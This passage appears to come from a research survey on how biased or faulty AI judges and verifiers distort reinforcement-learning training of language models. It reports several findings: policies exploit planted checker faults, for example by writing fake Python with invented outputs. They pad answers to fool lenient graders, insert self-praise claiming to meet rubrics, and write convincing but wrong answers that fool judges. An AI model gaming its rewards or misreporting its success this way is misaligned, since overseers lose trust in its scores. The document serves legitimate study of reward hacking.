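A rare trait gets an even stronger push each time it appears. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives figures for groups of 16 answers with right-or-wrong rewards. If eight answers earn the reward, each has an advantage of 1, but if only one does, its advantage is 3.87. GRPO's limit on updates hardly reduces this effect because it restricts how far a probability can change, not the size of the advantage.

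In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained models to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation, with 10 points for success and a small side reward tied to predicting what they would observe next. In groups where every attempt failed, the side reward could supply most of the difference between scores. With weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on the side reward, the advantages were about equally large, and the success rate fell to 1% or less each time. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored the success rate to its level without the side reward. A fixed rule computed this reward rather than an AI judge, but the arithmetic is the same for a judge's small bonus.

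*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li et al., 2025) describes a similar problem in image-generation models. The reward models gave nearly identical scores to similar images, and GRPO magnified the differences. Training against one reward model made images unnaturally dark, and training against another made them oversaturated, while the scores kept rising. Results improved when a judge compared images in pairs and each image's reward was the share of comparisons it won. This helps if the judge is more reliable at comparing than at grading, but a judge that prefers the darker image in every close comparison would still push the model toward darker images.

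Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges a bias most when the answers differ little in other ways. If their quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, a bonus of 0.05 changes the advantage by only about 0.05. *EFRame* (2025) warns that when every answer in a group is correct, or every answer is wrong, a side reward for brevity can decide the ranking by itself. *ArenaRL* (2026) describes a similar problem with noise late in training, when the answers have become so alike that the judge can hardly tell them apart. The division magnifies this noise too, which can stall training or make the policy worse. But magnified noise pushes the policy in different directions on different prompts, while a magnified bias pushes it in the same direction every time.

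Some developers use a variant called Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division. The advantages in the example then shrink to +0.025 and −0.025, so the policy takes much longer to pick up the habit. Without a KL penalty, it still moves in the same direction.

### Traits the policy rarely writes, and training that stops early

The formula for the best policy describes where training would end if it ran to completion and the model could represent any set of probabilities. Real training stops before that point. The covariance rule suggests that a trait grows fastest when about half of the answers have it and very slowly when almost none do. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it, because the policy has been moving toward the distorted target from the start.

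For rare traits, chance matters more than the formula, because the policy can learn from a trait only if it writes an answer that has it. When 1% of answers have the trait, about 92% of groups of eight contain no example and provide no push toward it. One pass through 117,000 prompts still produces more than 9,000 examples, which is enough to learn from. If the share is one in a billion, the 936,000 answers in a full pass will almost certainly contain none, and the policy can't learn the trait however highly the judge would score it.

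A developer therefore can't predict the damage from the judge's bias alone. The same bonus for compliments could make them dominant in a policy that already opens a tenth of its answers with one, yet have no effect on a policy that never does. Researchers can test this directly by planting a known error in the judge and choosing triggers that the policy writes more or less often. A harmless bias can also begin to take effect during training if new examples teach the policy to write a favored phrase it never used before.

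## What happens when the judge's errors are planted on purpose

A researcher can take a program that checks answers exactly, make it wrong in a chosen way, and train a policy on the altered scores. The original program can still serve as the gold standard. In one experiment, a policy learned well even though the checker reversed its rewards on 40% of the questions. In another, a policy lost almost all its ability because the checker accepted any answer that contained a particular word. The kind of error clearly matters, but the rate may matter too, because random errors have sometimes done as much damage as consistent ones.

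### How much random error a policy can absorb

For a checker that can only accept or reject, *Rate or Fate?* combines both kinds of mistake in one number:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct answers that it rejects. J is therefore the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted.

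If p is the share of the policy's answers to a prompt that are wrong, the theory gives

speed at which p changes = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the training step size and σ is the standard deviation of the checker's scores. Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether wrong answers become rarer or more common.

Errors can delay learning for a long time even when J is positive. Late in training, ten times as many steps cut the share of wrong answers to about a hundredth of its previous value if the checker makes no errors, but only to about a tenth if it sometimes rejects correct answers. Training with a fixed number of steps may therefore end before the policy catches up.

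Lv and colleagues showed that training can work even when J is low. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for every answer to randomly chosen questions. Reversing the rewards for 40% of the questions lowers J to 0.2, but the model's score on the MATH-500 test still rose from 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. Training failed when they reversed the rewards for 50% of the questions, which lowers J to zero.

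Plesner and colleagues found similar tolerance in programming. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems with three tests each, and reversed all the test results for randomly chosen groups of answers. Late in training, policies trained with up to 20% of groups reversed scored within 1 percentage point of the error-free runs, and those trained with 30% reversed scored about 2 points lower. With 15% reversed, the policy at its best wrote fully correct programs 81.6% of the time, compared with 81.4% without errors. But the evaluation used only 90 problems, and the loss at 20% could be nearly 3 points within the margin of error.

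Some models are less tolerant. Gupta and Joshi report that in Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although J was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's weak reasoning, since it also did poorly with correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi also cite a study with a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, in which randomly reversing rewards lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model.

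The harm from random errors also depends on how they are distributed. When Plesner and colleagues reversed 10% of the verdicts on individual answers, or 10% of individual test results, the best scores of two models fell by 3.0 to 4.6 points. When they reversed the verdicts for 10% of whole groups of answers, the scores fell by less than 1 point. Unaffected groups can outweigh reversed ones, but reversing single verdicts changes which answers look best within a group.

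Lv and colleagues reversed whole questions because they expected errors on single answers to slow training a little and barely affect the result. Plesner and colleagues made only one or two runs for each kind of single-answer error, but their results suggest that reversing whole questions, which produced the 40% figure, is actually a mild form of noise.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* adds a different objection, that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong reference answers used in earlier research were correct. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on those answers had produced large gains. With the correct ones removed, the policy finished 8 to 10 points below one trained on correct references and did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in the requested box.

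Although these wrong references favored the model's own habitual errors, the policy couldn't learn a general way to exploit them, because a wrong answer rewarded on one question earns no reward on the next. For this kind of error, the error rate predicts the damage well. The average loss grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong references to 9.8 points with 100%.

Human mistakes had a similar effect. Of 600 examples sampled from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, 62% contained errors. Policies trained on the original sample were 5 to 12 points less accurate than policies trained on a corrected version.

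### One accepted word

Egashira and colleagues planted errors in the checker that a model can learn to trigger. They trained two models on arithmetic with long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check the answers exactly. Before training, the models got about four out of five wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers after training against checkers with different faults.

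| Fault in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
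| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Accepting a random half of all wrong answers lowered Qwen's score by about 3 points, while accepting any answer that contained "python" destroyed its ability to do the task. The policy wrote something that looked like Python code, followed it with a made-up output, and gave that number as its answer. When the accepted word was "Certainly," the policy put it in front of ordinary working that was mostly correct. Training stalled because nearly every answer now earned the full reward, which left GRPO with few differences in reward to learn from.

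J does not explain the collapse. The "python" checker never rejected a correct answer, so J could not fall below zero, and the theory then predicts at worst that learning stops. The theory compares correct answers with wrong ones, but a policy that is still bad at arithmetic can change its method of answering more easily than its accuracy. Early in training, answers with ordinary working earned a reward about one time in five, while answers with fake code earned it every time.

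Consistent rejections did much less harm. One checker rejected every answer in English, so almost nothing earned a reward at first. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both could then learn the arithmetic.

Checkers that accepted near misses give the clearest evidence against judging a checker by its error rate. One accepted answers that were slightly too high or too low. Another accepted near misses in only one direction, so it initially made fewer mistakes, and the first checker made all of those too. Yet policies trained against the one-sided checker did worse, especially OLMo. Egashira and colleagues suggest that this checker pushed policies toward consistently overestimating or underestimating.

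Results were similar with other random seeds, with two other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo.

### Which triggers spread

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between "python" and "Certainly" by how often the policy already writes the trigger and by the trigger's conditional advantage. Researchers can measure both before training. The conditional advantage is the average GRPO advantage of the answers that contain the trigger, computed from the exact checker's scores. It shows whether those answers are better or worse than average.

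Suppose 20% of the answers to each question are correct. The average score is then 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so a correct answer has an advantage of +2 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.5. If 30% of the answers with the trigger are correct, the trigger's conditional advantage is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.5 = +0.25. If only 10% are correct, the conditional advantage is −0.25.

To test the idea, Egashira and colleagues trained OLMo3-7B about 60 times, each time against a checker that accepted a different three-word phrase. Four of the phrases show the pattern:

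| Accepted phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of answers with it at the start | Product | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | −0.017 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | −0.008 | 89% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | +0.011 | 72% |
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | +0.033 | 68% |

The phrase "reason step by" appears in the instructions, and the policy learned to repeat the instructions instead of answering. Answers containing "Let me verify" also tended to be worse, but that phrase was rarer, and the policy learned to solve the problems without it. Answers containing either of the other two phrases tended to be better, so those phrases became more common along with correct working. Training then stalled, as it had with "Certainly."

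Gupta and Joshi summarize these results with the rule that accuracy loss follows conditional advantage times initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues treat the two as separate factors, which fits the table better. As the product increases from −0.017 to +0.033, accuracy rises from 2% to 89% and then falls to 68%, so the product alone can't rank the cases by accuracy loss. A frequent trigger that correlates with bad answers tends to cause collapse, while a rare one tends to disappear. A trigger that correlates with good answers tends to stall training whether it is frequent or rare.

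Even the rarest phrase tested appeared in at least 5% of answers. A Qwen model already trained to follow instructions never wrote "python" on these problems, and it learned about as well as it would have with a perfect checker.

The checker also has to reward the trigger reliably. When "python" earned a reward for a wrong answer only 80% of the time, learning was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy didn't exploit the word and learned almost normally. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage. But conditional advantage depends only on the exact checker's scores, which don't change with how often the faulty checker rewards the trigger.

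A likelier explanation is that a policy adopts the trigger only if it earns more reward than solving the problems normally. If fake code is rewarded half the time, the policy gets more reward from calculating the answers once it can solve more than half of the problems. This suggests that the error rate matters, since the same mistake was ruinous when the checker always made it and almost harmless when the checker made it half the time.

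Traits that are hard to control also spread less. When the checker accepted wrong answers within a certain length range, policies mostly failed to target that range, and the errors only delayed training. Policies did better when the range was wide or close to the length their answers would have reached anyway.

In the runs that had stalled, using the exact checker at one training step in ten restored most of the lost accuracy. When the trigger was "python", preventing the collapse took an exact check at every second step. Even with exact checks, the policies usually kept writing the trigger alongside correct working.

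### A bonus added to an AI judge's score

Unlike an arithmetic checker, which can only accept or reject an answer, a biased AI judge usually adds to a graded score. Wang and colleagues imitated this in a test environment called CHERRL. One Qwen3.5-27B judge graded each answer against a rubric, while another checked whether the answer had a chosen trait. The policy's reward was the grade, plus 0.5 if the trait was present. The grade without the bonus served as the gold standard, although it still contained any biases the judge already had.

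Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on either VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks, or health questions from HealthBench. They tested four traits on each dataset: particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a particular layout. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight runs. It did not pick up blessings on VerInstruct or the layout on HealthBench, perhaps because it rarely wrote them there.

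Wang and colleagues dated the start of exploitation to the step at which both the gap between reward and grade and the share of high-scoring answers with the trait had passed set thresholds. They also measured how each trait related to quality during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. They used an odds ratio, which is the odds that a good answer has the trait divided by the odds that a poor answer has it. A ratio above 1 means that the trait is more common in good answers. The last column of the table gives the trained policy's score on HealthBench or, for VerInstruct, on IFBench, a separate test of instruction following.

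| Dataset | Trait | Odds ratio | Exploitation begins | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | step 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Particular words | 0.91 | step 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | step 460 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Particular words | 1.09 | step 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | step 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | step 478 | 23.7 |

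The same training without a bonus gave scores of 47.4 on HealthBench and 33.3 on IFBench, so every exploited bias lowered the policy's score. Within each dataset, exploitation began earlier for traits that correlated with good answers. Training that improves the answers also makes these traits more common, which gives the bonus more examples to reinforce.

On both datasets, self-praise was the last bias to take hold and left the policy with the lowest score. This fits the arithmetic results, where rewarding a phrase that tended to appear in good answers stalled training but did not ruin the policy. A trait's link to quality may help it spread early and limit how much it harms the policy. Six runs with one small policy and one judge model are too few to establish this.

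Wang and colleagues repeated some of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. Exploitation still began later for traits with lower odds ratios, and once it began, a larger bonus hardly sped it up. In the layout run on VerInstruct, the trait took about 140 steps at every bonus size to spread from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers. This may be partly because GRPO divides the scores by their spread.

How quickly the policy learned each trait seems to have depended on how well it could already produce that trait. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for each trait directly, it produced the layout 66% of the time and each of the others at least 95% of the time.

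Some of the damage would have been easy to miss. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, the policy that learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5, while the policy trained without a bonus scored 8.5. Monitors that looked at each training step separately missed three of the six exploited biases, but an AI agent that compared answers from early and late in training found all six.

### Lenient graders and noisy graders

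Scoring a model's explanations exactly, rather than its final answers, allows a closer comparison of consistent and random errors. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked a request. The rules used ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested. There were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could compute exactly which features decided each one. A perfect explanation cited those features and no others. The model scored 0.731 before reinforcement learning and an average of 0.871 after training on the exact score.

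One faulty grader checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. An explanation that cites every feature always passes this test, so the policy learned to cite more features than necessary. In one run, the average number of features cited rose from 5.1 to 8.6. In another, it rose from 6.0 to 7.5, and the grader's score reached 0.940 on new cases while the exact score fell to 0.667. A grader that checked whether the important features were present, but not whether unnecessary ones were, had a similar effect. Its score reached 0.974 while the exact score fell to 0.692.

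Other graders were noisy, misreading at random whether the explanation had cited each feature. When they misread 5% of features, the policy reached 0.821. At 15% it reached only 0.678 in one run and 0.648 in another, and at 30% it reached 0.641. Heavy noise therefore did about as much harm as leniency, and it did more than delay learning, because it left the policy worse than before training. These rates are higher than they sound, because at 15% a grader misreads at least one of ten features in about 80% of explanations.

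A developer watching the reward would have noticed noise more easily than leniency. The noisy graders' scores fell below the exact scores, which would have shown that something was wrong, but the lenient graders gave near-perfect scores.

Arunkumar and colleagues also measured each grader's selection error, which is how often it preferred the worse of two explanations. On a prepared set of examples, selection error was 13% for the grader that ignored unnecessary features and 14% for the one that misread 15% of features. The policies trained with these two graders were about equally good, as expected if the rate of error determines the outcome.

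But the lenient grader did its damage in half as many updates. In the other half of the steps, all the explanations in a group earned the same score, so the policy learned nothing. Arunkumar and colleagues took this into account with the formula

loss of quality ≈ k × selection error × share of steps with any learning signal

The best fit for k was 1.81 for graders that scored explanations too generously and 0.77 for those that scored them too harshly. The rate of error therefore matters for both, but each ranking mistake does about 2.3 times as much damage when the grader is generous. Repeating the experiments with different software gave a ratio of 3.2, with an uncertainty range of 1.0 to 10.5. Padding lowered quality in all ten repeat runs, but by only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiments. None of the several explanations tested accounted for the smaller losses.

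One grader in the study was an AI judge, Claude Haiku, which identified the features that each explanation cited. At the start of training, its scores averaged 0.884, well above the exact scores' 0.731. But it scored the worse explanation higher in only 9% of pairs, and raising every score by the same amount has no effect in GRPO. The policy reached 0.865, almost the same as with the exact score. This was a single run, and the judge's task was easier than most because it only had to identify what an explanation said, while a formula scored it. A judge comparing two short stories has much more room for bias.

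### From planted errors to natural ones

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the kind of error determines whether training slows, stalls or collapses, and that the error rate determines how much is lost in each case. Most of the evidence from planted errors fits this conclusion, but the noisy graders of access-rule explanations did more than slow learning, which is all that random error should do. It is less certain how well the conclusion applies to ordinary judges.

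The planted biases were mostly stronger and more regular than natural ones are likely to be. Egashira and colleagues' main experiments rewarded the trigger every time. CHERRL's bonus was half a point, on a scale where any grade above 0.5 counted as success. None of these experiments planted a bias as slight as a 55% preference for the longer of two equally good answers. A model might still learn such a slight bias, because GRPO divides by the spread of scores, which can magnify small differences. It might not learn an irregular one, though, since the policy ignored "python" when it worked only half the time.

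Studies of natural errors have had mixed results. In the study of faulty programming tests included in Gupta and Joshi's survey, wrongly accepted programs raised the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. The policy did not learn to produce more such programs over 800 steps.

Plesner and colleagues got a worse result when they replaced their Python tests with an AI judge that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy's true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's scores kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with real tests. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but a larger share of the programs the smaller judge accepted were wrong. The judges differed in both how many mistakes they made and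 what kind, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each difference mattered.

Lv and colleagues varied the accuracy of a reward model by training it on different amounts of human preference data. Policies trained with 75% and 85% accurate reward models gave similar answers to open-ended questions, and the policy trained with the more accurate one won only 4 percentage points more often than the other. A 65% accurate reward model produced a clearly worse policy. Reward model accuracy roughly predicted policy quality, at least over a short run of 200 steps.

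The models in these experiments are also small, mostly between 1.7 and 9 billion parameters. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. A larger policy may be better at producing a difficult trait, as CHERRL's layout results suggest, or it may rely less on a shortcut because it can already do the task.

A more decisive experiment would compare two versions of one AI judge that start with the same amount of error. One version would give a bonus to answers with a chosen trait, and the other would give the same bonus to the same number of answers picked at random. Researchers could reduce the bonus until it matched biases measured in real judges, and repeat the runs with several model families and with policies that write the trait more or less often. They would also have to keep measuring the judge's errors on the policy's latest answers, because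 only the bonus tied to a trait can spread to more answers during training. If both versions still produced equally good policies at natural levels of bias, a judge's error rate would be enough to predict the result.

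## Length, confident tone and formatting in judges and in the models they train

Nobody sets the size of a natural bias, so researchers have to measure it. They can check whether, across many real comparisons, the answers a judge chose were longer or more heavily formatted than the ones it rejected. But longer answers often contain more information, so researchers can't tell from this whether the judge prefers length or information. A stricter test is to take one answer, remove a single feature such as bold type, and have the judge compare the two versions.

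It is harder to show that the judge's bias caused a trained model's behavior. Suppose a judge gives answers higher scores when they contain lists, and a policy trained on those scores writes many lists. The policy may have written just as many before training, or it may have learned to write more because the better answers happened to contain them. The strongest evidence comes from training another policy on a different reward and comparing the two policies.

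### Length

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared the answers that judges chose with the ones they rejected. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares chatbots' answers, the chosen answers averaged 325 words and the rejected ones 239, a difference of 36%. When people voted on chatbots' answers on the LMSYS Arena website, the chosen answers were 20% longer. The questions and chatbots differed, so these figures don't prove that GPT-4 favors longer answers more than people do. In a third dataset, GPT-4 graded answers separately for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the chosen answers were only 13% longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that format influences the result less when the criteria are specific.

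In an early study, *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues traced a preference for length from the comparisons to the policy. They fitted reward models to three datasets and used those reward models to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO, a reinforcement learning method older than GRPO. In the WebGPT dataset, people had compared answers to general questions. In Stack, users' votes decided between answers to technical questions. In RLCD, a language model had been told to write one helpful and one unhelpful reply, so nobody had to compare them. Lengths in the table are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

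| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer was longer | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Correlation of length with the reward model's score | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

In WebGPT, people preferred the longer answer about as often as the imaginary judge of bread-dough answers did. The scores from the reward model fitted to their choices were closely related to length, and the policy's answers then more than doubled in length. The preference for length therefore grew in the reward model and again during the policy's training.

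Singhal and colleagues traced the growth of the length bias in the reward model to a small number of easy comparisons. In most pairs, the model gave the two answers nearly equal scores. In the pairs it ranked confidently, the longer answer was usually the preferred one, and when a confident ranking was wrong, the model had usually scored the longer answer higher.

Singhal and colleagues calculated the last row of the table by sorting answers into bands 20 tokens wide and measuring how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT the average reward rose by 0.82, but only 0.02 of that came from higher scores at the same length. The figure is rough because few answers after training were as short as those before it. Tripling the weight of the KL penalty kept the average length at 120 tokens, and 15% of the reward gain was then not due to length. Stack's share may be higher because its answers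 were already close to the length limit and could not grow much.

Training on rubrics can make answers shorter. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to follow complicated instructions, with about seven criteria for each prompt. The average answer shrank from 1,097 to 733 tokens while the average rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. The gain in score may be slightly overstated, because the same 81 prompts were used to choose the best stage of training and to report the result. The experiment also doesn't establish that the judge favored short answers for being short, since they may have scored higher by breaking fewer instructions.

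### The case for longer answers

A longer answer can be a better one, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge. They tested this by training policies on a reward that ignored the content of an answer completely:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The reward is highest when the answer is exactly the target length. OpenAI models prompted to imitate human raters then compared each trained policy with the model it started from. Policies trained only on length won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on the full reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%.

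These results could mean that the reward models had taught the policies little except length, or that the AI raters too readily favored longer answers. Another comparison suggests that the raters weren't judging by length alone. Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers from the original model and kept the longest. Answers chosen this way won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, although they were longer than those of the policies trained on length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the trained policies had to add description instead. Without the penalty, training on length alone gave win rates of 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

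Singhal and colleagues removed some of the comparisons until longer answers no longer had an advantage, then trained new reward models on the rest. On Stack, the resulting policy wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and the AI raters preferred them to the usual policy's 257-token answers 57% of the time. Much of the extra length was therefore unnecessary. On WebGPT, the new reward model agreed with people in only 53% of comparisons, down from 62%, so reward models had learned little from this data apart from length.

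AI judges with rubrics can also reward additions that do not help. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. Even with a strong judge, the model improved mainly on criteria that require something to be present, and it did so as its answers grew longer and made more claims. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the model met 42.5% of such criteria after training, up from 27.6%. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%.

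The judges without a rubric rated the trained policy's answers as less accurate, less relevant and less concise. These judges may also be biased, but a bias toward longer answers would have favored the trained policy. Mahmoud and colleagues describe the link between the criteria, length and lower quality as a correlation. They did not train a policy on the same rubrics with length held fixed, which would have tested whether the criteria caused the padding.

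### Bold type, lists and emoji

Zhang and colleagues used the stricter test for formatting. They collected answers with a particular feature and made a copy of each without it, giving 200 pairs per feature that were otherwise identical. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which a judge preferred the version with the feature, counting a tie as half a win. A judge with no preference would be near 50%, give or take about 7 points due to chance.

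| Judge | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (prompted judge) | 90 | 76 | 87 | 89 |
| Skywork-Critic (generative reward model) | 99 | 89 | 97 | 85 |
| FsfairX (fitted reward model) | 96 | 69 | 15 | 60 |
| ArmoRM (fitted reward model) | 98 | 51 | 55 | 29 |

All four judges strongly preferred bold type but differed on emoji and tone. Training against Skywork-Critic would therefore reward a policy for adding emoji, while training against FsfairX would reward it for removing them. Zhang and colleagues also give examples in which bold type led GPT-4 to choose the answer with the worse content.

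A 98% win rate means that the judge reliably gives bold type a bonus, but the bonus may be small. Under best-of-n or GRPO, even a tiny bonus can be enough to make bold type dominant in the model's output.

Zhang and colleagues then tested how few pairs could create such a preference. They started with about 71,600 comparisons, removed the examples that contained the feature, and added a few pairs in which only the preferred answer had it. A reward model fitted to the cleaned data preferred lists 51% of the time. Adding about 100 list pairs, or 0.14% of the data, raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold type, adding 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%. So few pairs may have had such a large effect because the cleaned data contained no other evidence about the feature. In ordinary data, pairs in which the preferred answer lacked the feature would dilute them.

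They used these reward models to train policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes pairs of answers and makes the higher-scoring one more likely relative to the other. In the offline version, the policy writes all its answers before training starts. In the online version, it writes new answers after each round of training, and the reward model scores them. After one round on 20,000 prompts, the online policy used bold type and lists about as much as an offline policy trained on 60,000, and its use of both increased in later rounds. PPO, which also trains on newly scored answers throughout, produced more bold type and lists than offline DPO. Best-of-n sampling also exploited the reward models' preferences for these features.

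The researchers planted the preference themselves and compared reward models with and without it, so their results are good evidence that the reward model's bias causes the trait. But lists also became more common when Zhang and colleagues trained a policy on the reward model fitted to the cleaned data, which neither favored nor penalized lists when nothing else differed. Lists may have spread because they appeared in answers that scored higher for other reasons, as the covariance rule allows.

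### Confident and convincing answers

GPT-4 Turbo's 89% preference for an affirmative tone is barely visible in real comparisons. On AlpacaEval, 10.1% of the answers that GPT-4 chose had an affirmative tone, as did 9.1% of those it rejected. Two chatbots' answers usually differ in so many ways that tone rarely decides between them. In training, the judge compares several answers from one policy. These are often much more alike, so tone could matter more.

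Developers can also write a preference for confidence into a rubric by accident. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K2 model partly on the model's own comparisons of its answers. The rubric for these comparisons ruled out opening compliments, explanations of why an answer was good, hedges and disclaimers. It also favored a single clear answer when the user asked for a choice. Moonshot recognized that these rules could make the model overstate its certainty about ambiguous questions, but described this as a possible side effect, not a measured one.

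*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model on its own judgments of moral arguments. The model learned to give firm recommendations, and this habit carried over to other tasks "as decisiveness rather than as better judgment." Before any correction, the judge also favored longer answers, and each standard deviation of length added 0.30 standard deviations of advantage. A length penalty removed that preference, but the answers still grew longer, partly because firm phrases tended to appear in longer answers.

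In the same experiment, a developer who tested the judge only on human writing before training would have wrongly predicted what the policy would learn. Of the qualities the judge rated, its overall verdict agreed most often with rhetoric on arguments written by people, but followed rhetoric least on the policy's own arguments. On those, the overall score had a correlation of 0.94 with the judge's rating of dialectic (how well an argument deals with opposing views) and 0.53 with its rating of rhetoric.

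A judge without a reference answer may also accept an answer because it looks right. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school mathematics problems. The model wrote four answers to each problem and judged them itself, and Zhou then used DPO to train it to favor the accepted answers over the rejected ones. Zhou hid the correct solutions from both policy and judge and used them only to measure accuracy. A rigid answer format left the model little room to reason, so only 21% of its answers were correct at the start.

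After two rounds of training, the judge accepted 94% of the answers, up from 72%, but only 20% were correct. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. In a control experiment, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones and changed nothing else. Accuracy then rose by about 3 percentage points and the gap between acceptance and accuracy hardly changed, so the judge's verdicts caused the inflation, not DPO itself.

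The size of the gap follows from a simple identity:

share accepted − share correct = (share wrong × share of wrong answers accepted) − (share correct × share of correct answers rejected)

The gap therefore cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. At 21% accuracy the limit is 79 percentage points, and Zhou measured 74. When the model could reason step by step, it started at 84% accuracy, and the gap reached only 9 of a possible 16 points. The gap can grow largest in a policy that is often wrong, because it has the most wrong answers to make convincing.

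The wrong answers also fooled other judges, so they were not tailored to one judge's quirks. Gemma-3-12B, a Google model that had no part in the training, accepted 92% of them, up from 76% before training. The larger Qwen3-14B accepted 77%, up from 57%. Selecting answers without training had a similar effect. When a small model judged 16 of its own programs for each task, the gap between the share it accepted and the share that passed hidden tests grew from 20 to 59 percentage points. The share that passed rose only from 27% to 29%.

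Zhou did not measure confident wording, so these results concern convincing answers more broadly. Length does not explain them either, and the same kind of reward can make one model's answers shorter and another's longer. The wrong answers that the Qwen judge accepted became shorter on average, and they were neatly set out but contained arithmetic mistakes. When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, acceptance rose in three of five runs. In those runs the answers became longer, and the share cut off at the length limit rose from 14% to between 40% and 44%.

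Telling the judge to solve the problem again hardly helped, since it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own solution before considering the policy's, it accepted only about 1% of them. This method works where the judge can solve the problem and there is one answer to compare, which a request for a short story doesn't have. In the programming test, writing a solution first made the smallest judge worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong.

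### Self-praise and goblins

Some policies learn to claim in their answers that they have done well. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a policy increasingly claimed to have satisfied the rubric, even when its answer lacked the derivation or explanation that the user had requested. By step 600, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so only length penalties and other small parts of the reward could still rank them. Moonshot's ban on sentences that justify an answer targets the same behavior. Wang and colleagues also produced it deliberately by planting a bonus for self-praise in CHERRL.

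The right wording can raise a judge's score even when nobody trains the model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic system that kept revising an AI agent to raise a judge's score. The score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the system found keywords that the judge scored highly, though nothing in the record of earlier revisions had pointed to them. Someone who saw only the scores could not have distinguished this from real progress.

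OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a much odder habit, using goblins and gremlins in metaphors, to a reward. After the company released GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more common. "Nerdy," a personality that users could select, accounted for 2.5% of answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin," so the word was about 80 times as frequent in Nerdy answers as in the rest.

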